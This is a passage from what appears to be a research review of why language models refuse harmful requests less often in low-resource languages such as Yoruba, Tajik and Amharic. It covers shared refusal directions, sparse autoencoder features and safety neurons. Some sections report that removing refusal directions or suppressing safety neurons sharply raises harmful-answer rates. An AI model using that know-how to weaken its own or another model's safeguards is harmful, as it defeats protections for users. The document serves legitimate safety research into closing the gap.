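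Their method may also make the directions look more alike. Before computing a direction, they dropped the harmful requests that the model showed no inclination to refuse. The directions therefore describe the model's internal state when it is at least leaning towards refusal. The directions could be parallel in every language even if the model seldom leaned towards refusal in some of them.

### How a shared mechanism can leave a gap

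Suppose a model refuses whenever a request's score on the shared direction exceeds 5. Suppose also that the scores in every language are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, and only the averages differ.

| Language | Average score, harmful | Average score, harmless | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10 | 0 | 99% | 1% |
| Language A | 4 | 2 | 31% | 7% |
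| Language B | 4 | −6 | 31% | 0% |

The mechanism is the same in all three languages, and harmful requests score higher than harmless ones in each. But the model refuses only 31% of harmful requests in A and B. In A, the scores barely separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Lowering the threshold to 3 would raise refusals of harmful requests to 69%, but the model would then also refuse 31% of harmless ones. In B, the scores separate the two kinds of request as well as in English but are all 6 points lower, so a threshold of −1 would make the model as reliable as it is in English.

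Counting only refusals of harmful requests doesn't distinguish A from B, but they need different remedies. A model with A's problem has to learn to recognise harm better in that language. For B, adjusting the scores or the threshold would be enough.

### Poor separation or lower scores

Wang and colleagues favour an explanation like A. They measured separation with silhouette scores. For each request, let $a$ be the average distance between its internal state and those of the other requests in its own group (harmful or harmless), and $b$ the average distance to the states in the other group. The silhouette score is the average of

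$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The score approaches 1 when two groups are compact and far apart, and is near 0 when they overlap. English had the highest score in all three models, for example 0.50 in Llama compared with 0.22 for German. The states for harmful requests that a model answered lay between those for harmless requests and those for harmful requests it refused. When the researchers shifted the states for the answered requests towards those for the refused ones, compliance fell from 100% to between 0% and 25%, depending on the model and language.

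But the silhouette scores don't explain the Yoruba results. Yoruba scored 0.32 in Llama, well above German, yet Llama complies with most harmful requests in Yoruba and very few in German. Qwen shows the same mismatch. Gemma was the only model in which Yoruba had the lowest score of the languages tested. The silhouette score may be the wrong measure, since it uses distances in the whole internal state, most of which may be unrelated to refusal. It would also give languages A and B very different scores even though the model refuses equally often in both.

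Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, measured separation along the direction itself. They tested the same three models in 23 languages, including the low-resource languages Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba, using a single direction computed from ten high-resource languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the high-resource languages but only 43.9% in the low-resource ones. Yet the AUC, the share of pairs in which the harmful request scored higher than the harmless one, was far above the chance level of 0.5 in every language and above 0.85 in most. Harmful requests in the low-resource languages had lower scores on average, as in language B.

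The paper's title claims more than this evidence supports. If the scores follow normal distributions of equal width, an AUC of 0.85 means that even the best threshold misclassifies about 23% of requests. A low-resource language can easily have both problems, and Aziz and colleagues conclude only that a complete absence of harm information can't explain many of the failures.

They also used the shared direction to recover a good part of the missing refusals in low-resource languages. They calibrated a classifier on the model's internal state, using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each language. They then strengthened the direction for requests the classifier judged harmful and removed it for the others. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 9.8% to 12.7%.

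The remaining failures had different causes in different models. In Gemma, 94% occurred because the classifier misclassified a harmful request as harmless. In Qwen, 68% occurred even though the classifier was right and the researchers had strengthened the direction. To refuse in these languages, Qwen evidently needs either something more than a high score or a larger increase than the researchers applied.

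Even without any intervention, Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful requests and 39.8% of harmless ones in Yoruba, so most of its refusals there seem to have little to do with harm. Some may be statements that it can't understand or can't help, which Joad and colleagues would count as a different kind of refusal. The model that judged the answers also tended to label them as refusals when people did not.

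Ifebi and colleagues agree that the mechanism is shared but are more pessimistic about the least-resourced languages. They measured the margin between the average scores of harmful and harmless requests in three models. Along the main direction, the margin in Llama-3.1-8B was 2.8 in English and averaged 0.75 over the other languages. The corresponding margins were 9.7 and 5.3 in Qwen2.5-7B, and 6.1 and 3.8 in Aya-Expanse-8B. In the lowest-resource group, which includes Yoruba, Zulu and Guaraní, the margin was near zero in all three models. Four further directions that helped in English had margins near or below zero in other languages, so the researchers describe refusal across languages as effectively one-dimensional. Their procedure rewarded directions for working in other languages, which makes the main direction's success less surprising but the failure of the other four more convincing.

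In languages with somewhat more data, such as Hindi and Turkish, a classifier could recognise harmful requests from the model's internal state even though the model often failed to refuse them. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that the harm signal exists in those languages but is too weak to trigger a refusal. In Yoruba and Zulu, the classifier's performance fell towards chance in the late layers.

That is hard to reconcile with the results of Aziz and colleagues, who found usable separation between harmful and harmless requests in Yoruba in two of the same models. The difference may come from the harmless requests. Aziz and colleagues extended the dataset of Wang and colleagues, which takes its harmless requests from a general collection of instructions. A request for help with a burglary and a request for a soup recipe differ in topic as well as in harmfulness, so a model could separate them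 by recognising a few words. Ifebi and colleagues instead rewrote each harmful request into a harmless one with the same structure and length. A model that passes the first test in Yoruba but fails the second probably recognises the subject of a Yoruba request better than its intent.

The two groups also disagree about geometry. Ifebi and colleagues found angles of 40 to 65 degrees between the harm representations of English and other high-resource languages, and close to 90 degrees for the lowest-resource group. Even the smaller angles are far from parallel, with cosine similarities between about 0.4 and 0.8. But they compared the weights of trained classifiers, not differences between averages. With 770 requests per language and thousands of dimensions, many sets of weights separate the training examples almost equally well. Two classifiers can therefore point in different directions even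 if the model represents harm the same way in both languages, so the angles probably exaggerate the differences.

### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Ivanova's study is the main qualification to the claim of a universal direction because it applies Wang and colleagues' method to languages with much less data. The table gives her separation scores (silhouette scores, as above) for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and the compliance rate before and after she strengthened the English direction.

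| Language | Separation score | Compliance before | Compliance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.356 | 0.05 | – |
| Belarusian | 0.169 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Tajik | 0.065 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Bashkir | 0.046 | 0.88 | 0.41 |

The separation scores fit the poor-separation account much better here than they did in the original study. Yoruba fits too, with a score of 0.085. But for the 7-billion-parameter version of the same model, Wang and colleagues reported a Yoruba score of 0.29, higher than German's. Such a large difference between two closely related models is another reason not to rely much on this measure.

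Ivanova rightly describes the effect on Bashkir and Tajik as partial, but it is also large. Adding a direction computed only from English, without any training, raised refusals from 12% to 59% in Bashkir and from 8% to 57% in Tajik. The experiment used a single fixed strength, which may understate the direction's effect if these languages need a higher strength than English, as Aziz and colleagues found for others. But the experiment didn't measure refusals of harmless requests, which adding the direction can also increase. The result therefore shows that Qwen can refuse in Tajik, but does not show that it can tell which Tajik requests it should refuse.

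She also tested whether the directions transfer between languages by removing each one and counting how many of the model's refusals disappeared. Removing the English direction eliminated about 81% of the few refusals in Bashkir and 89% of those in Tajik. This supports a shared mechanism, since most refusals even in these languages depend on the English direction. Removing the Belarusian direction was also effective in English and Tajik, but much less so in Bashkir.

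The directions computed in Bashkir and Tajik transferred poorly. Removing the Bashkir direction barely changed English refusals, and it made the model refuse more often in Bashkir, where compliance fell from 0.88 to 0.72. The Bashkir direction is therefore hardly a refusal direction, as one would expect if the model seldom refuses in Bashkir. The average difference between harmful and harmless requests would then contain little refusal and mostly reflect other differences between the two sets, such as topic.

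Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 0.25 to 0.72 and in English from 0.05 to 0.33, far beyond the margin of error. Removing the Bashkir direction raised compliance in Belarusian to 0.44. Ivanova concludes that neither direction reliably affects refusal in any language she tested, which is too strong for Tajik. Tajik and, to a lesser extent, Bashkir seem to yield a diluted version of the shared direction.

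Layer depth may be part of the problem. The Bashkir direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the English one at layer 30, the layer the English direction came from, with a cosine similarity of about −0.01. The similarity peaked around layers 35 to 40 for Bashkir and 20 to 25 for Tajik. The model may therefore represent harm in these languages in much the same way as in English but at different layers, which a comparison at one fixed layer would miss.

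All of this comes from one model and three new languages, and the earlier doubts about machine translation apply here too, especially for Bashkir.

### From recognising harm to refusing

A model could also detect harm equally well in two languages but refuse in only one. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, looked for this in Sarvam-30B, an Indian model that reasons in writing before it answers. They tested it in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, and paired each harmful request with a similar harmless one.

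At layer 11 of 19, the harm directions were nearly the same in every language, with a cosine similarity of 0.90 between English and the Indian languages and 0.95 among the Indian languages. The middle of the model also carried much less information about language. A classifier could identify which of the six languages the input was in 99.6% of the time at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 and 96% at layer 18. The languages therefore share a harm direction even under a stricter comparison than Wang and colleagues used, at least when the developer built the model for those languages.

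The harm signal was weaker outside English, though. The English direction had a length of 37.4, compared with 22 to 25 for the other languages, so the average gap between harmful and harmless requests was about a third to two-fifths smaller in those languages, a difference that cosine similarity doesn't measure. When the researchers strengthened the harm direction at layer 10 throughout the model's reasoning and answer, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered and only 4% of harmless ones. A random direction of the same size produced refusals about 13% of the time. Unlike the Bashkir and Tajik experiment, this one shows that the shared signal can trigger refusals selectively.

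But Kompella and Mahajan found that a different direction separated refusals from answers. They computed it from the model's states when it refused and when it complied, and it was nearly at right angles to the harm direction in every layer. The difference between refusing and complying was small in the middle layers and by far the largest in the last one. They infer that the model recognises harm in the middle layers and produces the refusal late, by a separate process that unfolds over the course of the answer.

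Languages seem to share much less of the late stage. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which nearly every layer contains 128 small networks called experts and sends each token through six of them. For each language and layer, the researchers listed the ten experts whose use correlated most strongly with harmful requests. They measured the overlap between English and each other language as the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The average overlap was 0.43 at layer 11, or about six shared experts, and 0.03 at layer 18, no more than expected by chance. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, an unrelated model, the overlap also rose and then fell.

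If refusals depend on different experts in Tamil and English, safety training in English could leave the Tamil experts largely unchanged. But the overlap figures are only correlations, and the last layers produce words in a particular language, so the experts there would probably differ even if they had no part in the safety gap. Sarvam also reasons mostly in English, even when the request is in another language, so its refusals may depend less on that language than other models' refusals do. A more direct test would be to send Tamil requests through the English experts at layer 18 and count the refusals.

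## The case that safety features are tied to particular languages

The last layers of Sarvam-30B use almost entirely different experts for harmful requests in English and in Indian languages. A model built this way could recognise harm in every language but refuse reliably in only some of them. If the part that turns recognition into a refusal differs between languages, safety training in English might build that part for English and leave it weak or missing in Amharic. The main evidence that safety features are tied to particular languages comes from comparing models' internal states across languages and from changing sparse autoencoder features, but most of it is also compatible with a shared mechanism.

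### How much of the English signal survives

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* covers Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Its dataset, LoDNA, is based on Do-Not-Answer, an English collection of questions for testing models' safeguards. The researchers machine-translated the questions and had native speakers correct the translations. Native speakers then rewrote each question the way people in their community would naturally phrase it. LoDNA therefore has both a literal and a culturally adapted version, which is an improvement on the many benchmarks that contain only literal translations.

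The main measurements cover three instruction-tuned models, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. A fourth model, AfriqueQwen-8B, appears only in plots and in a reading of its answers. For each language, the researchers took the average internal state on harmful requests and subtracted the average on safe ones. Call the result $r_{\text{en}}$ for English and $r_\ell$ for another language $\ell$. The retained component is the share of the English difference that reappears in the other language:

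$$\text{retained component} = \frac{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_\ell}{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{en}}} \times 100\%$$

Going from safe to harmful requests in the literal Swahili version moves Llama's internal state 4.73 along the English direction, compared with 17.32 in English, so the retained component is 27.3%. The table gives the values at layer 16, with the literal version first and the culturally adapted one second.

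| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 3.7% / 2.4% | 5.8% / 4.9% | 8.6% / 6.6% |
| Hausa | −0.6% / −2.9% | −1.6% / −3.7% | 1.0% / −2.2% |
| Amharic | 2.1% / 1.9% | −7.4% / −7.6% | −1.2% / 0.5% |
| Swahili | −7.4% / −7.7% | 27.3% / 27.7% | −1.1% / −2.3% |

Every value except the one for Swahili in Llama is below 10%, and half of all values are negative. A negative value means harmful requests in that language score lower on the English direction than safe ones.

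The retained component equals the cosine similarity of the two differences multiplied by the ratio of their lengths, so it falls if the signal points in a different direction or is weaker. For Swahili in Llama, the cosine similarity is 0.46 and the Swahili difference is 59% as long as the English one. Kompella and Mahajan's figures for Sarvam-30B imply a retained component of 53% to 60% for its Indian languages, with nearly all the loss due to shorter lengths. On this measure, the African languages look very different from languages that a model was built for.

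Cultural adaptation made little difference to the retained component, changing it by at most 3.2 percentage points and sometimes increasing it. If the English signal is missing in these languages, unfamiliar idioms aren't the main reason.

### Safe requests from different sources

The comparison has a serious weakness that the paper does not list among its limitations. The safe requests come from a different dataset for nearly every language. The English ones come from a collection of prompts for safety research, the Twi ones from a set of parallel English and Twi texts, and the others from instruction datasets. The difference between harmful and safe requests therefore also includes any other differences between those sources, such as topic, length and style.

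An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model's internal state consists of two numbers, one for harm and one for style. Harmful English requests average (4, 3) and safe ones (0, 0), so the English difference is (4, 3) and the bottom of the fraction is 25. Harmful Twi requests also average (4, 3), because the model represents them exactly as it does in English. The safe Twi texts, however, differ in style and average (0, 8). The Twi difference is then (4, −5), and the top of the fraction is 16 − 15 = 1. The retained component is therefore 4%, which makes 96% of the signal seem to have disappeared even though the model treats harm identically in the two languages.

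The same problem affects the paper's argument that the model encodes the concepts but doesn't connect them to its safety mechanisms. The researchers infer this because the differences for literal and adapted requests are nearly parallel, with cosine similarities between 0.95 and 0.996. But they subtracted the same safe texts in both cases, so anything peculiar to those texts appears in both differences and makes them look alike.

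Aziz and colleagues avoided this problem by translating one set of harmless requests into every language. Their study shares two models and two languages with LoDNA, so the two can be compared fairly directly. The "strengthened" column shows refusals after they used their calibrated classifier to decide when to strengthen the shared direction.

| Model and language | Retained component (literal) | Harmful requests refused | Harmful requests refused, strengthened |
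|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Swahili | 27.3% | 38.6% | 53.7% |
| Llama, Amharic | −7.4% | 9.8% | 32.3% |
| Qwen2.5, Swahili | −1.1% | 22.9% | 56.6% |
| Qwen2.5, Amharic | −1.2% | 4.4% | 32.2% |

LoDNA's exception seems to be real, since Llama refused harmful requests in Swahili far more often than in Amharic and refused only 0.8% of harmless Swahili ones. But Qwen2.5 refused about five times as often in Swahili as in Amharic, even though its retained component is almost the same in both languages. The direction from high-resource languages also separated harmful requests from harmless ones in all four cases, which is hard to reconcile with retained components at or below zero.

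The choice of layer might explain part of the conflict in Llama. Aziz and colleagues found that removing the shared direction reduced Llama's refusals most at layer 10, well before LoDNA's layer 16. In Qwen2.5 the most effective layer was 15, so the choice of layer can hardly explain the conflict there. The studies' different safe texts seem a more likely explanation, although their harmful requests also differed.

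### From internal states to answers

The LoDNA researchers thought automatic judges were too unreliable for these languages, so they did not measure refusal rates. They instead computed the probability that a model would begin its answer with one of a list of standard refusals, such as "I'm sorry" or the Swahili "Samahani". This probability averaged 1.05% for literal requests and 1.15% for adapted ones. They concluded that the models fail to begin a refusal more than 98.8% of the time.

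That is almost certainly too pessimistic, because only refusals that use a phrase on the list count. One of the paper's examples is a cautious Swahili answer from Llama that opens with "Sina uwezo" ("I am not able"). Aziz and colleagues' Swahili refusal rates of 38.6% for Llama and 22.9% for Qwen2.5 also suggest that the list misses most refusals. The measure also doesn't follow the internal geometry very well. Hausa had retained components close to zero but the highest refusal probability, 3.6% for literal requests, while Swahili had only 0.2%.

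The native speakers' notes on the models' answers are more informative. Qwen2.5 answered two Twi questions in French, saying that the questions seemed to be in Wolof, and produced badly corrupted Amharic script. AfriqueQwen answered some Twi questions with invented Bible verses. The paper presents a Swahili answer from Mistral as a case of the model clearly understanding a harmful request and complying anyway, but the observation printed beside that answer describes the model's understanding as limited. At least some of these failures seem to come from not understanding the language, which would weaken any safety mechanism, whether it is shared across languages or specific to one.

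The plots of internal states are also inconclusive. Harmful and safe requests in each African language mostly form one compact cluster, away from the harmful English requests. Safety training can't have caused the same pattern in AfriqueQwen, which has had further training on African languages but no safety tuning. The clusters may show little more than that models represent the input language, as Martins and Dunn found at every layer of a small Llama model.

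LoDNA therefore gives good reason to test safety in these languages, and its adapted questions should help. Its evidence that the English signal is absent is much weaker, and the researchers call for experiments that change the models' internal states.

### Features for harm and features for a language

In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) did change models' internal states, though in better-resourced languages. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B in English, Chinese, German, Arabic, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Russian and Hindi. Their main dataset has 7,745 potentially harmful questions about technology, which they machine-translated from English. Three language models judged each answer by majority vote.

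They used sparse autoencoders to split each layer's internal state into features. An autoencoder here is a pair of matrices. One converts the state into a long list of feature activations, most of them zero, and the other rebuilds the state by adding up a fixed vector for each active feature:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

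To find safety features for Hindi, Upadhyaya and Sikdar measured how well each feature's activation predicts whether the model's answer to a Hindi question will be harmful. They used mutual information, which is zero if the activation is unrelated to whether the answer is harmful. Suppose half the answers are harmful, and a feature is active before 80% of the harmful ones and 20% of the harmless ones. Knowing whether it is active then provides 0.28 bits of information, out of a possible 1 bit. Features that are more active before harmful answers count as harm features, and the rest count as harmless features. The researchers kept the five highest-scoring features of each kind for every language and layer.

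They chose five language features in the same way, by how well each one distinguishes Hindi prompts from prompts in the other seven languages. They then compared the sets using Jaccard overlap and decoder cosine similarity. Jaccard overlap is calculated as it was for Sarvam-30B's experts. Two sets of five with one feature in common contain nine different features, so their overlap is 1/9, or 0.11. Decoder cosine similarity compares the vectors that the features add to the residual stream. For each feature in one set, they took the cosine similarity with the closest feature in the other set, then averaged the five results. Random vectors in these models would score about 0.02.

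The table shows the decoder cosine similarities in the last third of each model's layers, where the safety features carry the most information about the answers.

| Comparison | Llama | Qwen2.5 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm and language features of the same language | 0.30 on average | 0.34 on average | 0.08 to 0.13 |
| Harm features of the most similar pair of languages | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
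| English safety features and those of any other language | at most 0.09 | at most 0.25 | at most 0.10 |

In Llama and Qwen2.5, harm features resemble language features most in these late layers, and Hindi in Qwen2.5 has the highest similarity, at 0.57. In Gemma the two kinds of feature are largely separate, and six of the eight languages have no late-layer overlap between them.

The English results best fit the view that safety features are tied to particular languages. In Qwen2.5, Arabic and Russian share many harm features, with a Jaccard overlap of 0.52, but English safety features do not closely resemble those of any other language. If refusals in Hindi or Arabic relied on the same features as refusals in English, one would expect more similarity. In Llama, safety features differ considerably even among the non-English languages.

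### What the autoencoder may add

A sparse autoencoder can make a shared safety mechanism look like several language-specific ones. Suppose a model represents harm with one direction $h$ in every language, and marks German text with a direction $d$ and Russian text with a direction $u$, all at right angles and of equal length. A harmful German request then contains $h + d$. The autoencoder's training rewards it for describing the state with few features, so it may learn a single feature for "harmful German request", with the vector

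$$\frac{h+d}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The feature for harmful German requests has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the German-language feature, but only 0.5 with the feature for harmful Russian requests. This makes the harm features look tied to their languages, although the model uses the same $h$ in both languages. Switching off the feature for harmful German requests would also remove some of $d$ and might make the model stop writing German.

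The autoencoder's training text may also explain why English looks isolated. For Llama and Qwen2.5, nearly all of that text came from a large general text collection and a set of chat conversations, both mostly in English. An autoencoder trained on a lot of English can learn narrow features for it and may use broad ones for other languages.

Comparisons between models are even less certain. Upadhyaya and Sikdar trained their own autoencoders for Llama, with about 33,000 features per layer, and for Qwen2.5, with about 115,000. For Gemma they used existing autoencoders with a different design and about 16,000 features. These had been trained on the version of the model before instruction tuning. They leave open whether pretraining data, safety training or architecture explains why entanglement differs between the models, and the differences between the autoencoders could also contribute.

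The labels are also a problem because the judges were told to count incoherent answers as safe. A "harmless" feature may therefore predict a refusal, a useful and innocent answer, or nonsense. This may partly explain why the paper's conclusions about harmless features are inconsistent. According to its discussion, these features are more language-bound than harm features in Llama and Qwen2.5, which would make refusals harder to transfer. But in its results, harmless features in Llama's late layers are more similar across languages than harm features are.

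A preliminary experiment posted on an online forum suggests that a feature can change its meaning between languages. In Gemma-2-2B, a feature that predicted refusals in English predicted non-refusals in Japanese. The author chose features from about 16,000 candidates by their correlation with refusal in English, using 200 machine-translated items. At the usual 5% threshold, up to 800 features would pass by chance, and most of those would lose or reverse their correlation in any new sample. A reader also pointed out that the responses were only 30 tokens long, so a polite Japanese opening might have reached the limit before the refusal appeared.

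### Changing the features

Upadhyaya and Sikdar also switched safety features off or strengthened them during the first 100 tokens of each answer, because correlations can't show whether these features affect answers. The similarity column gives the decoder cosine similarity between the changed features and the language features at that layer.

| Change | Similarity | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | Fully fluent answers after |
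|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi harm features off, Llama | 0.52 | 27.2% | 8.2% | 76% |
| Hindi harm features off, Qwen2.5 | 0.54 | 50.9% | 19.6% | 79% |
| Hindi harm features off, Gemma | 0.04 | 10.9% | 7.5% | 95% |
| German harmless features stronger, Llama | 0.09 | 28.3% | 16.2% | 92% |

Intervening on five features out of tens of thousands cut harmful Hindi answers by 70% in Llama and 61% in Qwen2.5, but both models also wrote noticeably less of their output in Hindi. Gemma kept to Hindi, but the intervention cut its harmful answers by only 31%. Some of the apparent safety gain could come from damage to the models, since an incoherent answer counts as safe. In Llama, this could account for the whole fall in harmful answers, which was 19 percentage points. In Qwen2.5, harmful answers fell by 31 percentage points but only 21% of answers were less than fully fluent, so at least 10 points of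 the reduction must have another cause.

The researchers repeated the experiment in Llama with the same features, using requests from MultiJail. Switching the features off reduced harmful answers by about seven points in each of four languages. It also shifted answers away from the right language, by 4% in English, 11% in Arabic, 20% in Vietnamese and 23% in Chinese. The shift was smallest in English, where harm and language features were least similar, but Vietnamese and Chinese did not follow the order of their similarities.

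The output language changed most clearly when the researchers replaced Vietnamese safety features with Chinese ones at layer 19. The share of lines in Vietnamese hardly changed in Llama and fell by 5 percentage points in Gemma. In Qwen2.5, where the two sets of features were very similar to each other and to language features, it fell by 61 points, and the share of harmful answers fell from 19.6% to 15.6%.

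They then ran a control with different safety features, chosen because they had almost no similarity to language features. Harmful answers fell from 19.6% to 17.2%, and the model kept writing Vietnamese. So even in Qwen2.5, some features affect safety without affecting the language much. Entanglement is a good reason to check the output language after editing a model's safety features, but it doesn't show that language-bound features cause the safety gap.

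### Why the findings seem to conflict

Wang and colleagues found nearly parallel refusal directions across languages in the same three models. The results differ partly because the studies made different comparisons. Wang and colleagues contrasted harmful requests with harmless ones, which mainly isolates how the model detects harm. Upadhyaya and Sikdar used only potentially harmful questions and contrasted harmful answers with harmless ones, which is closer to how the model selects its response.

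Models could well recognise harm and produce refusals at different depths. In Sarvam-30B, harm directions are similar across languages in the middle layers, while the difference between refusing and complying is largest in the final layers. Upadhyaya and Sikdar also found that safety features in Llama and Gemma were most alike across languages in the middle layers but predicted the answers best in the late ones. Recognising harm might therefore rely largely on features shared across languages, while producing a refusal might depend more on the particular language.

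Kompella and Mahajan provide some further support for a language-bound late stage. They compared experts whose use tracked harm itself with experts whose use tracked the category of harm, such as one kind of crime instead of another. At layer 18, the overlap between English and the other languages was 0.03 for the harm experts and 0.12, about three times the chance level, for the category experts. The late harm experts might differ only because the last layers write in a particular language, but writing in different languages evidently doesn't make every kind of expert differ completely.

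Even so, the late stage seems able to produce refusals in the Indian languages once the harm signal is strong enough. When the researchers strengthened the shared harm direction at layer 8 alone, the model refused 93% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, compared with 29% at layer 14 alone. If each language's late experts were the main obstacle, strengthening an earlier signal should not have worked so well.

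Amharic in Qwen2.5 provides better evidence for a missing late stage. Aziz and colleagues' classifier correctly identified 84% of the harmful requests from the model's internal state, and they strengthened the shared direction each time. Qwen2.5 still failed to refuse 52% of all harmful requests even though the classifier had recognised them. The model may lack whatever turns the signal into an Amharic refusal. Alternatively, the increase may have been too small for Amharic, since low-resource languages generally needed a larger one, or the model may write Amharic too badly to produce a recognisable refusal.

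Ivanova found that the Bashkir direction most resembled the English one at a different layer than the Tajik direction did. LoDNA's main table covers only layer 16, so it could miss a signal that appears in earlier or later layers. Also, none of Upadhyaya and Sikdar's eight languages is as low-resource as LoDNA's, so there is no comparable evidence about safety features in Twi or Hausa.

### Do language-specific neurons cause the gap?

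None of these experiments changed language-specific neurons. A limited search of the literature found no study that changes such neurons and measures the effect on refusal, though one may exist. It therefore seems to be unknown whether these neurons cause the safety gap.

Researchers have changed language neurons many times, but they measured things other than safety. Tang and colleagues tested text prediction and open-ended answers, and Zhao and colleagues tested reasoning, knowledge and text generation. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) activated language neurons during translation, reading comprehension, inference and question answering. It also switched off the neurons of one high-resource language after another in Llama-3.1-8B, and the model fell back on other languages. Without its English and French neurons, it answered mostly in Russian.

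*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) reports the effect of switching off 1,000 neurons that help LLaMA3-8B convert its internal representation into the output language. The model often wrote gibberish, but sometimes it gave a coherent, relevant answer in another language. If an answer can keep its content when its language changes, a refusal might too. The model would then decline an Italian request in English, which would suggest that its Italian output neurons don't determine whether it refuses.

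The closest published experiment may be *Soteria* (2025), which selects the attention heads (the units that move information between tokens) that matter most for each language and removes a direction associated with harm from them. In one version, the researchers edited only heads that ranked highly in at least 75% of the languages, and harmful answers still became less frequent in high-, medium- and low-resource languages. Safety edits can therefore work through components that many languages share. But attention heads are not feed-forward neurons, and removing a harm direction from a head is different from switching off the head's contribution to a language.

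The number of neurons specific to a language doesn't seem to explain the gap. In Llama-3.1-8B, LAPE identifies 822 French neurons and 871 Japanese ones, but Wang and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned model complied with 2.3% of harmful requests in French and 25.0% in Japanese. English has only 61 LAPE neurons and the lowest compliance rate. These counts depend heavily on the method, so they are weak evidence, but they give no reason to expect a model to refuse harmful requests less reliably in a language with few neurons.

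A direct test could start with German, in which the same model refuses reliably. Researchers would switch off its German neurons, first in the early layers and then in the late ones, and compare the results with switching off the same number of random neurons. For both harmful and harmless requests, they would need to count refusals, harmful answers and irrelevant answers separately, because a damaged model may write nonsense instead of refusing.

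If early German neurons feed a shared mechanism, switching them off should lower the request's score on the shared refusal direction, and strengthening that direction should restore the refusals. If late German neurons are part of a German refusal mechanism, switching them off should reduce refusals while the score stays high and the model still answers ordinary German questions well. If refusals hardly change in either case, that would count against both ideas.

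Even a clear result in German would not explain why a model complies with most harmful requests in Tajik. To explain that, researchers would have to strengthen or train the Tajik neurons and check whether the model refuses more harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

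## Whether repairing selected neurons closes the gap

Most published attempts to repair the safety gap change safety neurons rather than language-specific neurons. Safety neurons are units that matter when a model refuses harmful requests but not when it answers ordinary ones. Researchers usually take the model's behaviour in English as the standard for other languages, so the repairs test the two explanations for the gap. If all languages share one refusal mechanism, training a small set of units linked to English should make a model safer in other languages, including those missing from the training data. If safety features belong to particular languages, the benefit should mostly be limited to the languages in the training data.

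### Which results can separate the explanations

Most of the repairs train a model on refusals in the same languages that researchers later test it in. Success in these tests is weak evidence for a shared mechanism, and a formula in *Who Bridges Safety?* (Miao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why.

Let $L_{\text{bn}}$ be the training loss for Bengali refusals, which is low when the model finds the correct refusals probable. Let $g_{\text{en}}$ and $g_{\text{bn}}$ be the gradients of the English and Bengali losses, the directions in which a change to the shared weights would raise each loss fastest. A small training step of size $\eta$ on both languages, with a weight of $\alpha$ on the Bengali examples, changes the Bengali loss by approximately

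$$\Delta L_{\text{bn}} \approx -\eta\left(g_{\text{bn}}\cdot g_{\text{en}} + \alpha\,\lVert g_{\text{bn}}\rVert^2\right)$$

The product $g_{\text{bn}}\cdot g_{\text{en}}$ measures transfer, since it is positive when English and Bengali training push the weights in similar directions. The other term comes from the Bengali examples and is never negative. If the gradients are (3, 4) for English and (4, −3) for Bengali, their product is zero, so the English examples don't change the Bengali loss, but with $\alpha = 1$ the Bengali examples still lower it by $25\eta$.

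A model that refuses better in Bengali after training on Bengali refusals therefore fits both explanations. More informative tests set $\alpha$ to zero, either by training only on English or by leaving Bengali out of a multilingual training set.

### Safety neurons shared with English

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, looked for safety neurons in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each language $\ell$, they ranked units by how much each one affects the model's output, once on harmful requests and once on ordinary ones. They took the highest-ranked units for harmful requests, removed those that also ranked highly for ordinary requests, and then checked which of the rest were on the English list too:

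$$\text{Safety}_\ell = \text{Top}_\ell(\text{harmful}) \setminus \text{Top}_\ell(\text{ordinary}), \qquad \text{Shared}_\ell = \text{Safety}_\ell \cap \text{Safety}_{\text{en}}$$

Their units are rows and columns of the attention matrices, so none of them can be among the feed-forward neurons that LAPE finds.

Miao and colleagues used feed-forward neurons. They scored each neuron by its contribution to refusals, excluded those that matter for ordinary requests, and linked the remaining neurons in neighbouring layers into what they call safety pathways. Two neurons are linked if they fire together unusually often on harmful requests, or if changing one noticeably changes the other. A pathway is shared if it appears in both English and another language.

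Both teams suppressed the units they had found and measured the harmful-response rate on AdvBench-x, a set of harmful requests translated into several languages. The table gives the rise in percentage points.

| Units suppressed | Languages in the average | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attention safety neurons | English and six others | 25.9 | 36.8 |
| Attention safety neurons shared with English | The six others | 9.5 | 6.3 |
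| All safety pathways | Languages other than English | 50.2 | 28.9 |
| Safety pathways shared with English | Languages other than English | 59.1 | 21.3 |

Suppressing the same number of random units never raised the rate by more than three points, so all four sets matter for refusal. But Zhang and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that suppressing the shared subset does comparable damage to suppressing all the safety neurons. The two averages cover different languages, but that can't explain the difference. Even if suppressing all the safety neurons had made Qwen3-8B give harmful answers to every English request, its average in the other six languages would still have risen by about 13.6 points. The corresponding minimum for Llama is about 27 points, more than four times the effect of suppressing the shared subset.

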